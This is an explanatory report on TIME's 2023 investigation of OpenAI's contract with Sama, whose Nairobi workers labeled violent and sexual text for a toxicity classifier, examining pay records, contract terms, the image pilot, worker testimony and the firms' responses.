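# TIME's 2023 investigation of OpenAI's Kenyan data labelers at Sama

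## What OpenAI bought from Sama, and how TIME reported it

On 18 January 2023, TIME reported that OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, had paid the outsourcing firm Sama to have workers in Nairobi, Kenya, read and classify descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. The article, *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023), found that the workers took home about $1.32 to $2 an hour. OpenAI used their labels to help build a detector of toxic text, which it later put into ChatGPT.

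### Sama, and OpenAI's problem in 2021

The workers' employer was Sama, a San Francisco firm called Samasource until 2021, according to the news site Truthout. Sama's workers label data, sorting examples by hand into defined categories so that a machine-learning system can learn the categories. Perrigo listed Google, Meta and Microsoft among its clients and said it employed labelers in Kenya, Uganda and India. Fairwork (2025), an Oxford-based research project that rates working conditions, added NASA, Sony, Verizon and Walmart to the client list and put the workforce at over 3,000 people in Kenya and about 300 in Uganda. Much of the work is harmless, such as marking roads, trees and traffic signs in pictures, which the team that took on the OpenAI project had been doing beforehand, as its leader recalled in The Wall Street Journal's podcast episode *The Hidden Workforce That Helped Filter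 Violence and Abuse Out of ChatGPT* (2023).

Sama marketed itself as an "ethical AI" company. At the time of Perrigo's article, it claimed to have helped lift more than 50,000 people out of poverty. Sama's *Ethical AI* (2022), which the company has since updated, gives the figure as more than 65,000. Sama is a certified B Corporation, which means it meets the social and environmental standards of the nonprofit B Lab. This reputation helped Sama win the OpenAI work. In a statement for TheWrap's *He Helped Train ChatGPT*, an OpenAI spokesperson gave Sama's "commitment to good practices" as one reason for hiring the firm.

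OpenAI needed the labels because GPT-3, the language model that preceded ChatGPT, wrote fluently but also produced violent, sexist and racist remarks. It had learned from hundreds of billions of words scraped from the internet, and Perrigo wrote that cleaning that text by hand would have taken hundreds of people decades. OpenAI was also trying to expand its sales at the time and wanted a content filter for its GPT models, according to the journalist Karen Hao, who interviewed the Kenyan workers for the Journal and spoke about them in Scientific American's *OpenAI’s Secrets are Revealed in Empire of AI*. Microsoft had already seen the risk of launching a chatbot without a good filter in 2016, when it took Tay offline within days because the chatbot had begun posting hateful remarks.

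In late 2021 OpenAI signed three contracts, with a stated value of about $200,000, for Sama to label text about sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. Sama set up one team for each subject. Starting in November 2021, OpenAI sent tens of thousands of passages, some around 100 words long and others well over 1,000. Workers told the Journal that the early passages were no more than two sentences long and that later ones were as long as five or six paragraphs. Junior labelers, whom Sama called agents, read each passage and assigned it a category and often a subcategory. Quality analysts checked their choices. At first the workers did not know that OpenAI was the client.

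### How a toxicity classifier works

A toxicity classifier is a model that reads text and estimates how likely it is to be sexual, hateful or violent. Social media companies such as Facebook had built such detectors before OpenAI did. OpenAI published its method in August 2022 in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022). The paper, by eight OpenAI staff, describes the system behind the company's Moderation endpoint, which lets software developers check text for undesired content.

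The work begins with definitions. Markov and colleagues used five main categories and graded three of them by severity:

| Category | Undesired | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual | S3: involves minors; S2: acts that could be illegal in real life; S1: other erotic content | S0: medical, educational or other non-erotic text |
| Hateful | H2: threats or calls for violence; H1: derogatory stereotypes or support for hateful statements | H0: neutral mentions of a group, or hate speech quoted for comment |
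| Violence | V2: extremely graphic; V1: threats or support for violence | V0: neutral depictions in context |
| Self-harm | Graphic description or support | |
| Harassment | Text that may torment or annoy real individuals | |

The next step is collecting passages, which is hard because the worst material is rare. Only 0.04% of the user prompts that OpenAI sampled included self-harm. The researchers first had GPT-3 write examples from templates. Later they drew on text from OpenAI's customer traffic and used an early version of the classifier to help choose what people should label. They took some passages at random, some that the classifier scored as probably toxic, and some on which it was least certain, with a score near 0.5. About 40% of the passages chosen this way received at least one undesired label, against 3.4% of passages chosen only at random. This saves a great deal of labeling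 time, but it also means that a person who reads a hundred passages sees about forty bad ones instead of three or four.

People then label the passages according to written instructions. Vague instructions force labelers back on their own judgment, and the resulting inconsistencies confuse the model, so OpenAI held regular calibration sessions on cases where outside annotators and its own auditors disagreed, and rewrote the instructions afterwards. The auditors could not simply count how often a labeler agreed with them. In a random sample a labeler who marked everything as safe would agree about 97% of the time. They used the F1 score instead:

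F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of a labeler's "undesired" marks that are correct, and recall is the share of truly undesired passages that the labeler catches. A labeler who marks everything as safe catches nothing and scores zero. For each category, the auditors checked ten passages that labelers had marked as undesired and ten that the model rated more likely than not to be undesired.

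Training adjusts the model until its scores match the human labels. OpenAI started from a small GPT model and gave it eight outputs, one for each of the five categories and one for each of the three most serious subcategories (S3, H2 and V2). The model learns only from the labeled examples, not from the policy itself, so it can learn the wrong rule. An early version rated the phrase "all immigrants" on its own as hateful, possibly because 17 of the 21 training examples containing it were labeled undesired.

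Labeled samples from real traffic made OpenAI's classifier much better at detecting self-harm content. Markov and colleagues tested versions of the classifier on that traffic, using a measure on which 1 is perfect. A version trained on about 90,000 public examples scored 0.063 for self-harm. Adding 69,000 synthetic examples raised the score to 0.086, and then adding 60,000 labeled samples from the traffic raised it to 0.621.

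Developers use the finished classifier mainly to check a chatbot's answers before users see them, withholding any that score too high, and to remove toxic text from the training data for future models. OpenAI confirmed to TIME that Sama's work contributed to both uses. The protection is weaker outside English. Only about 5% of the samples in OpenAI's 2022 training set were in other languages, and Hao pointed out that ChatGPT's safeguards would work less well in Swahili, the native language of one of the labelers she interviewed.

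No public record shows whether Sama's labels went into the system described in the 2022 paper. Markov and colleagues thanked the "data workers" who handled sensitive content, and wrote that counselors vetted annotators beforehand and that annotators could opt out at any time, but they named no vendor. Two details suggest a connection. A former team leader at Sama told TheWrap that the options for sexual text included child sexual abuse material, erotic, illegal and nonsexual content, which is very close to the four sexual grades in the table. The Journal, citing an OpenAI research paper that it did not name, reported that some of Sama's passages came from the internet and that AI systems had written others, which fits the early stage of the published method. The connection is still an inference, since a company may well use similar categories in several projects.

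OpenAI still relies on human judgment for this kind of work, though in a different way. In *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), the company wrote that people still curate thousands of examples by hand for classifiers like those in its Moderation service. It also described a newer internal tool, Safety Reasoner, which reads the written policy directly and which OpenAI trained by rewarding it for matching human experts' judgments.

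### A passage that did not fit

One case in the documents that Perrigo saw shows how difficult the labeling could be. In early March 2022 a Sama employee was reading a sexually explicit story from an erotica site. One character clearly did not consent at the start, but their consent later became ambiguous. The employee asked OpenAI's researchers whether the passage should count as sexual violence. The document contains no reply, and OpenAI declined to comment.

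The labeler would probably have had to choose between S1 (erotic content) and S2 (acts that could be illegal) under the categories that OpenAI published five months later. Calibration sessions are meant for such questions, but Sama was already winding the project down by March, and the labeler may have had to decide alone.

### Labeling for a filter is not RLHF

Workers at Sama assigned passages to categories, and OpenAI used the categories to train a model, separate from the chatbot, that checks text. A developer can retrain or replace such a filter without changing the chatbot. Some later coverage classes this work as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), but in RLHF people rate or rank a chatbot's answers, and developers then train the chatbot itself towards answers that people rate highly.

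TheWrap described the Nairobi work as RLHF. OpenAI added to the confusion in July 2023, when a spokesperson quoted in ITWeb Africa's *OpenAI responds to Kenya’s ‘toxic work’ petition* called data annotation one of many streams of work "to collect human feedback". That phrase is broad enough to cover almost any labeling. The more specific accounts agree with each other, and none of them mentions ranking a chatbot's answers. OpenAI's statement to TIME refers to a tool for detecting toxic content, Hao calls it a content moderation filter, and the workers who spoke to the Journal describe reading and categorizing texts.

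### TIME's evidence

In February 2022, Perrigo published an investigation of Sama's work for Facebook, in which Sama employees reviewed violent and abusive posts. After it appeared, he learned that OpenAI had also been a client, as he told the Columbia Journalism Review in *Uncovering the labor exploitation that powers AI* (2023). OpenAI released ChatGPT while he was still reporting, so his story about an obscure contract came to involve the best-known AI product in the world.

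TIME's reporter had hundreds of pages of internal documents from Sama and OpenAI, including workers' payslips, a billing document and messages among Sama's executives. He also saw many of the passages that the labelers had read. He interviewed four Sama employees who had worked on the project, all of whom spoke anonymously because they feared for their livelihoods. Sama and OpenAI both responded with written statements.

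The documents are good evidence of what OpenAI ordered and agreed to pay, and OpenAI confirmed the central point, that Sama employees in Kenya had contributed to a detector that went into ChatGPT. The accounts of four workers out of about three dozen are weaker evidence about daily workloads and the quality of counseling, and Sama contradicted them on both points. No one outside OpenAI knows how much the detector depends on Sama's labels. OpenAI does not disclose its outsourcing partners, and Perrigo told CJR that Sama was "the only outsourcer that we know of" doing this work for ChatGPT.

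Reports differ on how many people did the labeling. Perrigo put the number at around three dozen across the three teams. The Journal reported about 50, and Wikipedia's *OpenAI and unions* gives 51. Four former workers petitioned Kenya's parliament over the project in July 2023. Musau (2023) names them in *Kenyan moderators behind ChatGPT want parliament to probe OpenAI, Sama over exploitation* but gives no total number of labelers. Staff turnover could explain the gap between three dozen and 50, but no one has confirmed this.

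The figure of 200 workers from the business news site Quartz is almost certainly a mistake. Sama cut about 200 jobs in Nairobi when it gave up its Facebook moderation contract in January 2023, and Quartz conflated those cuts with the end of the OpenAI project. Quartz also reported that the OpenAI workers watched videos, which was part of the Facebook moderators' job. The best available estimate of the number of OpenAI workers is about 36 to 51.

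### Timeline

Most of these dates come from Perrigo's article. The exact day labeling began is unknown. *Incident 450*, an entry in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, approximates it as 1 November 2021.

- Late 2021: OpenAI and Sama sign three contracts for text labeling.
- November 2021: OpenAI begins sending passages to Sama.
- February 2022: Sama starts a separate pilot project, collecting images for OpenAI.
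- 14 February 2022: TIME publishes its investigation of Sama's work for Facebook.
- 17 February 2022: Sama's chief executive, Wendy Gonzalez, tells senior colleagues that the company will wind down its work for OpenAI. The labelers hear the news later that month.
- March 2022: Sama delivers its last batch of labels, eight months before the contracts were due to end.
- August 2022: OpenAI publishes its paper on detecting undesired content.
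- November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- 10 January 2023: Sama announces that it will give up all remaining work with sensitive content, including its Facebook contract.
- 18 January 2023: TIME publishes Perrigo's report on the OpenAI project.

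## What the contracts, payslips and billing records show

OpenAI agreed to pay Sama $12.50 for each hour of labeling, while the agents who did most of the work took home between $1.32 and $1.44 an hour. Perrigo found the $12.50 rate in the three contracts from late 2021, and CBS News later reported that 60 Minutes had reviewed documents showing the same rate. Sama did not dispute the rate and told TIME what it covered.

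The contract rate was 6.25 times the $2 an hour that the best-paid quality analysts took home, and about 9.5 times the lowest agent pay. By Sama's pay figures, which are higher than TIME's, the rate was 3.3 to 8.6 times take-home pay.

According to Sama, the $12.50 hourly rate covered infrastructure, benefits, quality analysts and team leaders as well as agents' wages. Supervisors' wages explain only part of the gap between that rate and agents' pay. If every agent had their own quality analyst and team leader, and the leader earned $3.74 an hour, the most Sama said anyone on the project could earn, the three would together take home at most $7.18 an hour. That would leave $5.32 for everything else. The real wage bill was lower because agents made up most of each team. Sama did not tell TIME how much of the remainder went to taxes, benefits, office costs and profit.

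OpenAI never paid the full $200,000 stated in the contracts because Sama ended them early. OpenAI said the contracts were worth about $150,000 over the whole partnership.

### What an agent earned

According to three Sama employees, agents earned a basic salary of 21,000 Kenyan shillings a month ($170 by TIME's conversion). They also received a monthly bonus of about $70 because the material was explicit, and could earn commission for accuracy and speed. Perrigo calculated that agents working nine-hour shifts took home at least $1.32 an hour after tax, or $1.44 if they exceeded all their targets.

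Sama deliberately kept wages close to local levels. Its founder, Leila Janah, told the BBC in 2018 that the company avoided pay that would "distort local labor markets". Perrigo quoted the remark in *Inside Facebook's African Sweatshop* (2022), his report on Sama's Facebook moderators.

Sama told TIME that workers on the OpenAI project could earn between $1.46 and $3.74 an hour after tax, but declined to say which jobs paid near the top of that range. It gave Quartz different figures that same week. BigDATAwire's *OpenAI Outsourced Data Labeling to Kenyan Workers* (2023) reports that Sama said it paid between 26,600 and 40,000 shillings a month ($210 to $323), and that a comparable US wage would be $30 to $45 an hour.

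Sama's two statements about pay are hard to reconcile. At 45 hours a week, or 195 hours a month, the monthly range it gave Quartz works out to $1.08 to $1.66 an hour. Someone earning $3.74 an hour would make about $729 a month, more than twice the maximum in that range. The hourly range may include team leaders, or the monthly range may cover other staff.

The gap is smaller with TIME's figures. A $170 salary and a $70 bonus total $240 a month, or $1.23 an hour, nine cents below the minimum Perrigo reported. He did not publish how he calculated that minimum. The table shows calculations, which are not TIME's, for some possible explanations.

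| Assumption | Monthly pay | Hours | Pay per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIME's dollar figures, 45-hour week | $240 | 195 | $1.23 |
| Salary converted at the late-2021 exchange rate, bonus left at $70 | $257.50 | 195 | $1.32 |
| Salary and bonus both converted at the late-2021 rate | $265 | 195 | $1.36 |
| TIME's dollar figures, twenty nine-hour shifts a month | $240 | 180 | $1.33 |
| TIME's dollar figures plus $17 commission | $257 | 195 | $1.32 |

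The exchange rate matters because the shilling lost value between the project and the article. TIME's conversion implies about 123.5 shillings to the dollar, close to the rate in Sama's January 2023 statement to Quartz. The rate was about 111.5 when labeling began in November 2021, according to the Kenya Revenue Authority's *Exchange Rates for the Week Running 8th November 2021* (2021), and 112.49 by the end of that month, according to the National Bank of Kenya's *Monthly Economic Report November 2021* (2021). The table uses 112 shillings to the dollar.

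A month of twenty shifts is the simplest explanation, since it needs only one exchange rate and no commission, but Perrigo's Facebook report divided monthly pay by about 200 hours, and doing the same here would widen the gap. Commission is less likely, because $1.32 was meant to be the minimum. All of these explanations also assume that the $240 was agents' pay after tax. If it was their pay before tax, each explanation would also require some further payment.

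The exchange rate may also explain why Sama's minimum was higher than TIME's. If Perrigo converted hourly pay at the same rate as the basic salary, $1.32 was about 163 shillings, which was worth $1.46 at the early November 2021 rate. That is the bottom of Sama's range, so TIME and Sama may have been describing the same wage. In that case, the older exchange rate cannot also explain the nine-cent gap, and the number of hours is the most likely explanation.

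### How many hours the contracts bought

At $12.50 an hour, $200,000 buys 16,000 hours of work, or about 49 nine-hour shifts for each of 36 people. That is a little over two months of work, but the contracts were due to run until about November 2022, a year after labeling began. Employing 36 people full time for a year would have taken about 84,000 hours and cost OpenAI more than $1 million.

The smaller sum of $150,000 does not fit full-time billing either. It pays for 12,000 hours, but 36 people working full time from November to the end of February would have worked about 28,000. The gap would be wider with a larger workforce, such as the roughly 50 people The Wall Street Journal reported.

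Part of the answer may be that OpenAI paid only for agents' hours. Sama's statement that the rate included quality analysts and team leaders supports this. But if two-thirds of the 36 were agents, they alone would have worked nearly 19,000 hours by the end of February. Sama may also have built up the teams gradually, moved people between clients, or billed only for time spent on passages, not for training or breaks. The $200,000 could have been an initial estimate that OpenAI expected to exceed. Neither the contracts nor the invoices for the text work are public, so the published record does not settle the matter.

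This uncertainty affects how much Sama could have made from the project. If all 36 people worked on it full time for those four months, $150,000 comes to about $5.34 per hour worked. That is four times an agent's minimum take-home pay, rather than the nine and a half times implied by the $12.50 hourly rate. The $12.50 rate is well documented, but it does not show what Sama received for each hour it paid its staff to work.

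### The comparison with a receptionist

TIME compared the agents' pay with the minimum wage for a Nairobi receptionist, which it put at $1.52 an hour. Kenya's legal minimum wage depends on a worker's occupation, skill and location, according to DW. The rates in force during the OpenAI project dated from May 2018, and the government next raised them in May 2022, after Sama had delivered its last labels.

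Grant Thornton's *Wage Guide 2018* (2019) lists the minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi as 188.30 shillings an hour for workers hired by the hour and 20,904.90 shillings a month for those on monthly contracts. At about 124 shillings to the dollar, the hourly rate is $1.52, evidently the figure TIME used. At the November 2021 exchange rate, it was worth about $1.69.

But agents received a monthly salary, and the monthly minimum works out to much less per hour than the hourly minimum. *The Regulation of Wages (General) Order, 1982*, published by Kenya Law, requires employers to add a 15% housing allowance to the monthly minimum unless they provide free housing. The hourly rates already include housing. With the allowance, a receptionist's monthly minimum was about 24,041 shillings, which over 195 hours is 123 shillings an hour, or about $1.00 at TIME's exchange rate.

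The comparison also mixes pay before and after tax. According to WageIndicator's *Work and Wages*, Kenya's Labour Institutions Act defines remuneration as the cash an employer pays without deductions, except those the law allows. The minimum wage is therefore a pre-tax amount, while the $1.32 is what an agent had left after income tax. Both differences make the agents look worse paid relative to a receptionist than they were.

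The wage order does not list data labelers, so it is unclear which minimum applied to them. The closest occupations are clerical:

| Occupation in Nairobi | Monthly minimum (shillings) | With 15% housing allowance |
|---|---|---|
| Junior clerk | 17,561 | 20,195 |
| Copy typist | 18,320 | 21,067 |
| General clerk or receptionist | 20,905 | 24,041 |

An agent's basic salary of 21,000 shillings was 95 shillings above the receptionist's minimum before housing, and about 3,000 below it with housing included. The explicit-content bonus raised an agent's pay to roughly 29,600 shillings, well above every figure in the table. No published source shows whether the 21,000 included a housing allowance or Sama paid one separately, so these figures do not establish that Sama paid less than the law required. They are consistent with Daily Maverick's (2025) review of Karen Hao's book, which described the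 workers' pay as barely more than the minimum wage.

Sama's claim to Quartz that it paid "more than double the minimum wage" depends on a low benchmark. Its lowest monthly figure, 26,600 shillings, was just under twice the 2018 minimum for a general laborer in Nairobi, before housing, and only 27% more than the minimum for a receptionist.

### The image pilot

In the February 2022 pilot, Sama collected sexual and violent images for OpenAI. According to a billing document that Perrigo reviewed, OpenAI paid $787.50 for a sample batch of 1,400 images, or about 56 cents an image. That total equals 63 hours, or seven nine-hour shifts, at $12.50 an hour, which suggests that Sama charged the same hourly rate for the pilot as for the text work.

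The document sorts the images by OpenAI's internal labels. Some were labeled C4, for child sexual abuse. Others were labeled C3, which includes bestiality, rape and sexual slavery, or V3, which covers graphic death, violence and serious injury. Some of the images were illegal under US law, according to Perrigo.

Sama said that its agreement to collect images contained no reference to illegal content, and that OpenAI sent "additional instructions" referring to "some illegal categories" only after work began. Sama's East Africa team raised concerns with executives, who ended the pilot and gave notice that they would cancel the remaining OpenAI projects. Sama also introduced new checks on sales and fired the employees who had dealt with OpenAI, because they had not put the request through the proper channels.

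OpenAI blamed a miscommunication. It first confirmed that the 1,400 images included some in category C4. In a later statement, it said it had never intended Sama to collect such content and did not need it for its "pretraining filters". These tools remove unwanted material before a model learns from it. OpenAI said it told Sama it did not want the content as soon as it learned that Sama had tried to collect it. It also said it had not opened the images, so it could not confirm that any belonged in C4.

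OpenAI's two statements are compatible if the first described the labels on the files and the second described the images themselves. The two companies' accounts could also both be true if OpenAI sent Sama its full list of categories so that workers could recognize and sort images, and Sama read it as a list of what to collect. The wording of the additional instructions would show whether that happened, but neither company has published it. The billing document shows that Sama delivered files labeled C4 and that OpenAI paid for the batch, but not whether OpenAI asked for C4 images or what the files contained.

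OpenAI told TIME only that it wanted the images to make its AI systems safer. The mention of pretraining filters suggests the images were for an image model, and OpenAI was already developing image generators. Perrigo found no apparent connection between the images and ChatGPT.

### Why Sama ended the contracts

Sama attributed the cancellation to the image request. TIME's article also attributes it to the traumatic nature of the text work and the publicity from Perrigo's report on Sama's work for Facebook.

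For that report, published on 14 February 2022, Perrigo interviewed more than a dozen current and former Sama employees and reviewed hundreds of pages of company documents. He described an office in Nairobi where nearly 200 moderators watched videos of murder, rape and child sexual abuse and had a target of about 50 seconds for each decision. Moderators from Kenya took home about $1.46 an hour. In 2019 Sama had fired Daniel Motaung, a South African moderator who led an attempt to strike for better pay. Sama denied that a strike had taken place and said it paid its moderators three times the Kenyan minimum wage.

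The Facebook report caused Sama immediate trouble with clients. zeroG, a Lufthansa subsidiary, had its name removed from Sama's website and later stopped doing business with the firm. Four Sama employees told Perrigo that managers had given the report as the reason for ending the OpenAI work. Gonzalez, the chief executive, announced the decision to senior colleagues three days after publication, but gave no reason in the message TIME quoted.

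Trauma alone does not explain why Sama ended its work for OpenAI when it did. Since November, Sama had been paying agents extra to read explicit text, so it knew what the work involved. It also kept its Facebook moderators working on equally disturbing material for another year. Money may help explain why Sama treated the two clients differently, since its Facebook contract was worth $3.9 million, almost twenty times the stated value of the OpenAI contracts.

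The image request explains the timing better, and Sama's dismissal of the employees responsible suggests that executives took it seriously. But the request alone does not explain why Sama also dropped the text projects, which involved no illegal images. The Facebook report may explain that, since Sama was already under scrutiny for its treatment of moderators and had good reason to leave a client whose work could cause a second scandal. Both probably mattered, but TIME does not say when Sama delivered the images or when its staff objected to them, so Sama could have decided to leave before or after 14 February.

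### What the cancellation cost the workers

At a meeting, Sama's human resources staff told the labelers that the company did not want to expose them to such content again. One worker recalled that the labelers objected, because they had been supporting their families with the job.

Most of the labelers moved to lower-paying projects without the $70 monthly bonus. Others lost their jobs, though TIME does not say how many. Windows Central's *The human cost behind ChatGPT is worse than you think* reported that the employees were left with no jobs, which was true of only some of them. For an agent earning $240 a month before commission, losing the bonus alone cut pay by 29%, or about $560 over the eight months left on the contracts.

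The Facebook moderators' pay went up at almost the same time. In early March, Sama told them that each would receive an extra 20,000 shillings ($176) a month, according to *Facebook Content Moderators in Kenya To Receive Pay Rise* (Perrigo, 2022). The lowest-paid moderators would then take home about $2.20 an hour, which by TIME's figures was more than any agent or quality analyst on the OpenAI project had earned.

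## What the workers said, and how Sama and OpenAI answered

All four Sama employees who spoke anonymously to TIME said the work had mentally scarred them. One told Perrigo that he had recurring visions after reading a passage describing bestiality committed in front of a child. Perrigo told CJR that he had not expected text to have this effect, and understood it only when a source explained that material read daily for weeks or months gets into the mind and stays there.

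### Who has spoken

In May 2023, two workers spoke under their own names in *He Helped Train ChatGPT. It Traumatized Him* (Kantrowitz, 2023). Richard Mathenge had led a team on the project, and Mophat Okinyi was a quality analyst on that team. Okinyi described insomnia, anxiety, depression and panic attacks, and said his wife had left him in 2022 after seeing him change.

Okinyi told the story at greater length to The Wall Street Journal in July 2023. He had kept the nature of the work from his wife to avoid frightening her. After reading about child abuse all day, he began to avoid his young stepdaughter, and one evening he came home to find that she and his wife had gone. His wife declined to comment. The Journal also interviewed Bill Mulinya, another team leader, and Alex Kairu, who labeled violent text. Kairu said he became afraid of people and had such bad nightmares that he asked his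 brother to stay with him before he went to sleep.

On 11 July, the day the Journal's episode came out, Mathenge, Okinyi, Kairu and Mulinya petitioned Kenya's parliament. The petition turned their accounts into formal allegations but introduced no new witnesses. Mathenge gave more details that December in *Checking on the Progress of Content Moderators in Africa* (Hendrix, 2023). The following year, a fifth worker, Kings Korodi, told the Kenyan newspaper The Standard that he dreamed about what he had read and bought whatever antidepressants he could afford (Wangari, 2024, *Parliament told to investigate AI firm working conditions*). Karen Hao, who conducted the Journal's interviews, wrote about the Kenyan workers again in her 2025 book, *Empire of AI*.

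Much of this coverage relies on the same few people. These accounts come from five to nine workers, out of a workforce of about 36 to 51, depending on how many of TIME's four sources were among the five who later gave their names. Mathenge described to Kantrowitz a passage very like the one that had disturbed TIME's anonymous worker. He may have been that worker, or the two men may have read the same text.

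The five are also unrepresentative of the workforce. Mathenge and Mulinya were team leaders and Okinyi was a quality analyst, while most workers were agents. None of the five described working on the hate speech team.

### How many passages a day

Three of TIME's sources said Sama expected them to read and label between 150 and 250 passages in a nine-hour shift. A Sama spokesperson said the number was 70. The Journal reported that workers might read hundreds a day, and Mathenge told Wangari that the target was 250 to 350 "pages", by which he probably meant passages. OpenAI said it had set no productivity targets, so any quota came from Sama. Sama did track speed, since agents' commission depended partly on it.

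The length of the passages matters as much as their number. The table shows how long each quota would take to read at 250 words a minute, not counting the time to choose a label.

| Passages per shift | Time available for each | Reading time at 100 words each | Reading time at 1,000 words each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 (Sama) | 7.7 minutes | 0.5 hours | 4.7 hours |
| 150 (workers, low) | 3.6 minutes | 1 hour | 10 hours |
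| 250 (workers, high) | 2.2 minutes | 1.7 hours | 16.7 hours |
| 350 (Mathenge, high) | 1.5 minutes | 2.3 hours | 23.3 hours |

The higher quotas are possible only if most of the passages were short. Most were short early in the project, but they grew longer over time. Neither side gave dates, so both figures could be accurate for different months. Sama may have asked for 250 short passages a day in November and 70 long ones by February. Mathenge's account is harder to accept as it stands, because he said the texts were both numerous and very long. Even Sama's figure could mean a hard day, since 70 passages of 1,000 words add up to about the length of a novel.

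The size of the whole project allows a rough check of these figures. OpenAI's $150,000 paid for about 12,000 hours, or 1,333 nine-hour shifts. That would be about 93,000 passages at Sama's figure of 70 a shift, or 200,000 to 333,000 at the workers' figure of 150 to 250. TIME and the Journal both reported that OpenAI sent tens of thousands of passages, which fits Sama's figure better. But this is only slight support for Sama, because two or more people may have read each passage and the hours OpenAI paid for do not match the size of the workforce.

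### Counseling

TIME's four sources said that counseling sessions were unhelpful, and rare because of the pressure to be productive. Two said Sama offered them only group sessions, and one said managers repeatedly refused requests for individual sessions. Sama called it "incorrect" that workers had only group sessions. It said they were entitled to both individual and group sessions with licensed therapists, who were available at any time.

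The named workers complained mainly about the quality of the counseling. Mathenge told Kantrowitz that a counselor eventually came but was unqualified and asked questions such as "What is your name?" Okinyi told the Journal that sessions lasted 30 minutes to an hour and covered how his day had been and his plans for the future. Sama did not respond to Kantrowitz, but it told the Journal that workers also had prayer and meditation rooms and that its leadership had been unaware of the project's psychological impact.

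Mathenge's account to Hendrix conflicts with that last claim. He said that before the work began, Sama's human resources and counseling staff told labelers to ask for sessions whenever they needed them, but that nothing happened when the team asked. He said he raised this with management, then went to a director's office and warned that the team would take matters into its own hands. Managers considered this arrogant, he said, and Sama later ended his contract. Sama may have used "leadership" to mean executives in San Francisco, and a complaint in Nairobi might never have reached them. But the reason Sama's human resources staff gave the labelers for ending the work shows that at least some managers knew by February 2022 that the content was harmful.

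The petitioners wrote that they "were not afforded psychosocial support" at any time during the contract, according to Nairobi News' *ChatGPT trainers want Parliament to probe exposure to harmful content*. But two of the four had already described counseling sessions to journalists, so the complaint is too strong as written. It makes sense if they meant useful support.

The workers' account of the therapy they received doesn't necessarily contradict Sama's account of what they were entitled to. Therapists could have been available in principle while labelers had too little time to see them. Attendance records and the therapists' licenses would settle much of the dispute.

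### What Sama told workers beforehand

The petitioners said that nobody had informed them of the nature of the work. Truthout reports a narrower complaint, that their temporary contracts did not describe the job sufficiently. Either version is plausible given how they came to the project. Kairu joined Sama in May 2021 on a promise of training and career growth, Mulinya answered a LinkedIn advertisement for a team leader, and Mathenge first labeled laser-scanner images for self-driving cars. Sama later moved them to OpenAI's texts, so their original job descriptions may well have included nothing about sexual abuse or violence.

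Sama's published replies do not address the warning it gave. OpenAI told TIME it had understood that workers "could opt out of any work without penalization". None of the five named workers mentioned anyone opting out, and Mathenge told Hendrix that young recruits who depended on the paycheck found it very hard to object to anything. Workers who refused would probably also have lost the $70 monthly bonus, as workers did when they were later moved to other projects.

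Workers who stayed after the first week knew what they were reading, but it is unclear whether they had a realistic alternative. Mathenge said that during the pandemic "getting work in a developing country, it's a blessing in itself."

### What OpenAI accepted responsibility for

OpenAI confirmed to TIME that the work took place and called classifying and filtering harmful material a "necessary step" in reducing violent and sexual content in training data. It said Sama was responsible for workers' pay and mental health care. Its "previous understanding" was that Sama offered wellness programs and one-to-one counseling, let workers opt out, limited their exposure to explicit content, and gave sensitive material only to people with specific training.

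The word "previous" suggests that OpenAI no longer believed all of this, but OpenAI did not say which parts had proved wrong. In May 2023 it told Kantrowitz that it had asked Sama for more information about working conditions, and that Sama had then said it was leaving content moderation. OpenAI did not say when it asked or what Sama told it about the conditions. OpenAI also told the Journal it had not known that workers received only a small fraction of the $12.50 contract rate.

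OpenAI could have checked most of these assumptions during the project by asking Sama how many counseling sessions took place each month, how many hours each person spent on explicit text, what training they had, and how many had opted out. It could also have surveyed the labelers anonymously. It already had some contact with them, as the March 2022 query about an ambiguous passage shows. According to the Journal, OpenAI's researchers reviewed the texts before sending them to Nairobi, so the company knew what the labelers were reading. OpenAI's public statements do not mention any audit, visit or survey during the project.

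Perrigo noted that the Partnership on AI, a coalition to which OpenAI belonged, had warned that "a growing body of research" showed precarious conditions among people who do this kind of work.

In January, OpenAI had described mental health care as Sama's job, but its later statements put more emphasis on its own role. Its August 2022 paper on content detection had already mentioned vetting and opt-outs for annotators. In July, after the petition, a spokesperson told ITWeb Africa that the work should be done "humanely and willingly", and that OpenAI therefore sets and shares its own "ethical and wellness standards" for annotators. The statement did not set out the standards or explain whether they had applied to Sama's labelers in 2021, and OpenAI did not answer the petitioners' specific claims. When Wangari asked about the project in 2024, OpenAI declined to respond.

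### How far the testimony goes

The workers' accounts are good evidence that several people suffered during and after the project. They describe the same main symptoms, and many of the details match what each person read. Kairu, who read about stabbing and suicide, grew frightened when he saw someone holding a fork or a razor blade. Okinyi and Mathenge, who read about child abuse, had disturbing thoughts around children. Mathenge told Hendrix that the team was enthusiastic in the first week but that some members had become detached by the second, so he contacted them late at night to ask what was wrong.

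These details make the texts a likely cause, but they do not rule out others. The workers had low pay and insecure jobs, and the project took place during the pandemic. Okinyi's marriage may have had problems that he did not mention or notice. The accounts also rely on memory, in most cases from more than a year later. By the summer of 2023, some of the witnesses were organizing a union for moderators, which gave them a stake in how the public saw the work, although the work may equally have led them to organize.

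The testimony also cannot show how common the harm was. People who suffered most have more reason to talk to journalists, which would make the harm look more common than it was. Fear of losing work would keep others quiet and make it look less common. TIME's sources gave that fear as their reason for staying anonymous.

The petitioners said they had developed severe mental illnesses, including post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), depression and sexual dysfunction. The press accounts cite no clinical assessment of the group. Caroline Gichie, a clinical psychologist who had not assessed the labelers, told Wangari that in general, many days of distressing content can cause PTSD, and that how a person copes affects whether the full disorder develops. Evidence about Sama's Facebook moderators cannot substitute for an assessment of the labelers, because the moderators watched images and videos,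 often of real violence.

Some of Mathenge's answers to Hendrix deserve less weight. When Hendrix asked whether the job had included giving ChatGPT adversarial prompts, meaning inputs designed to provoke bad responses, Mathenge replied "Absolutely. Yes." But every detailed account of the project, including his own to Kantrowitz, describes reading and labeling text, and OpenAI did not release ChatGPT until eight months after the work ended. He also answered "Absolutely" when Hendrix asked whether he knew about the collection of sexual and violent images, but then talked about his team's distress, so this adds nothing to what TIME reported about the image pilot.

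### Pride in the work

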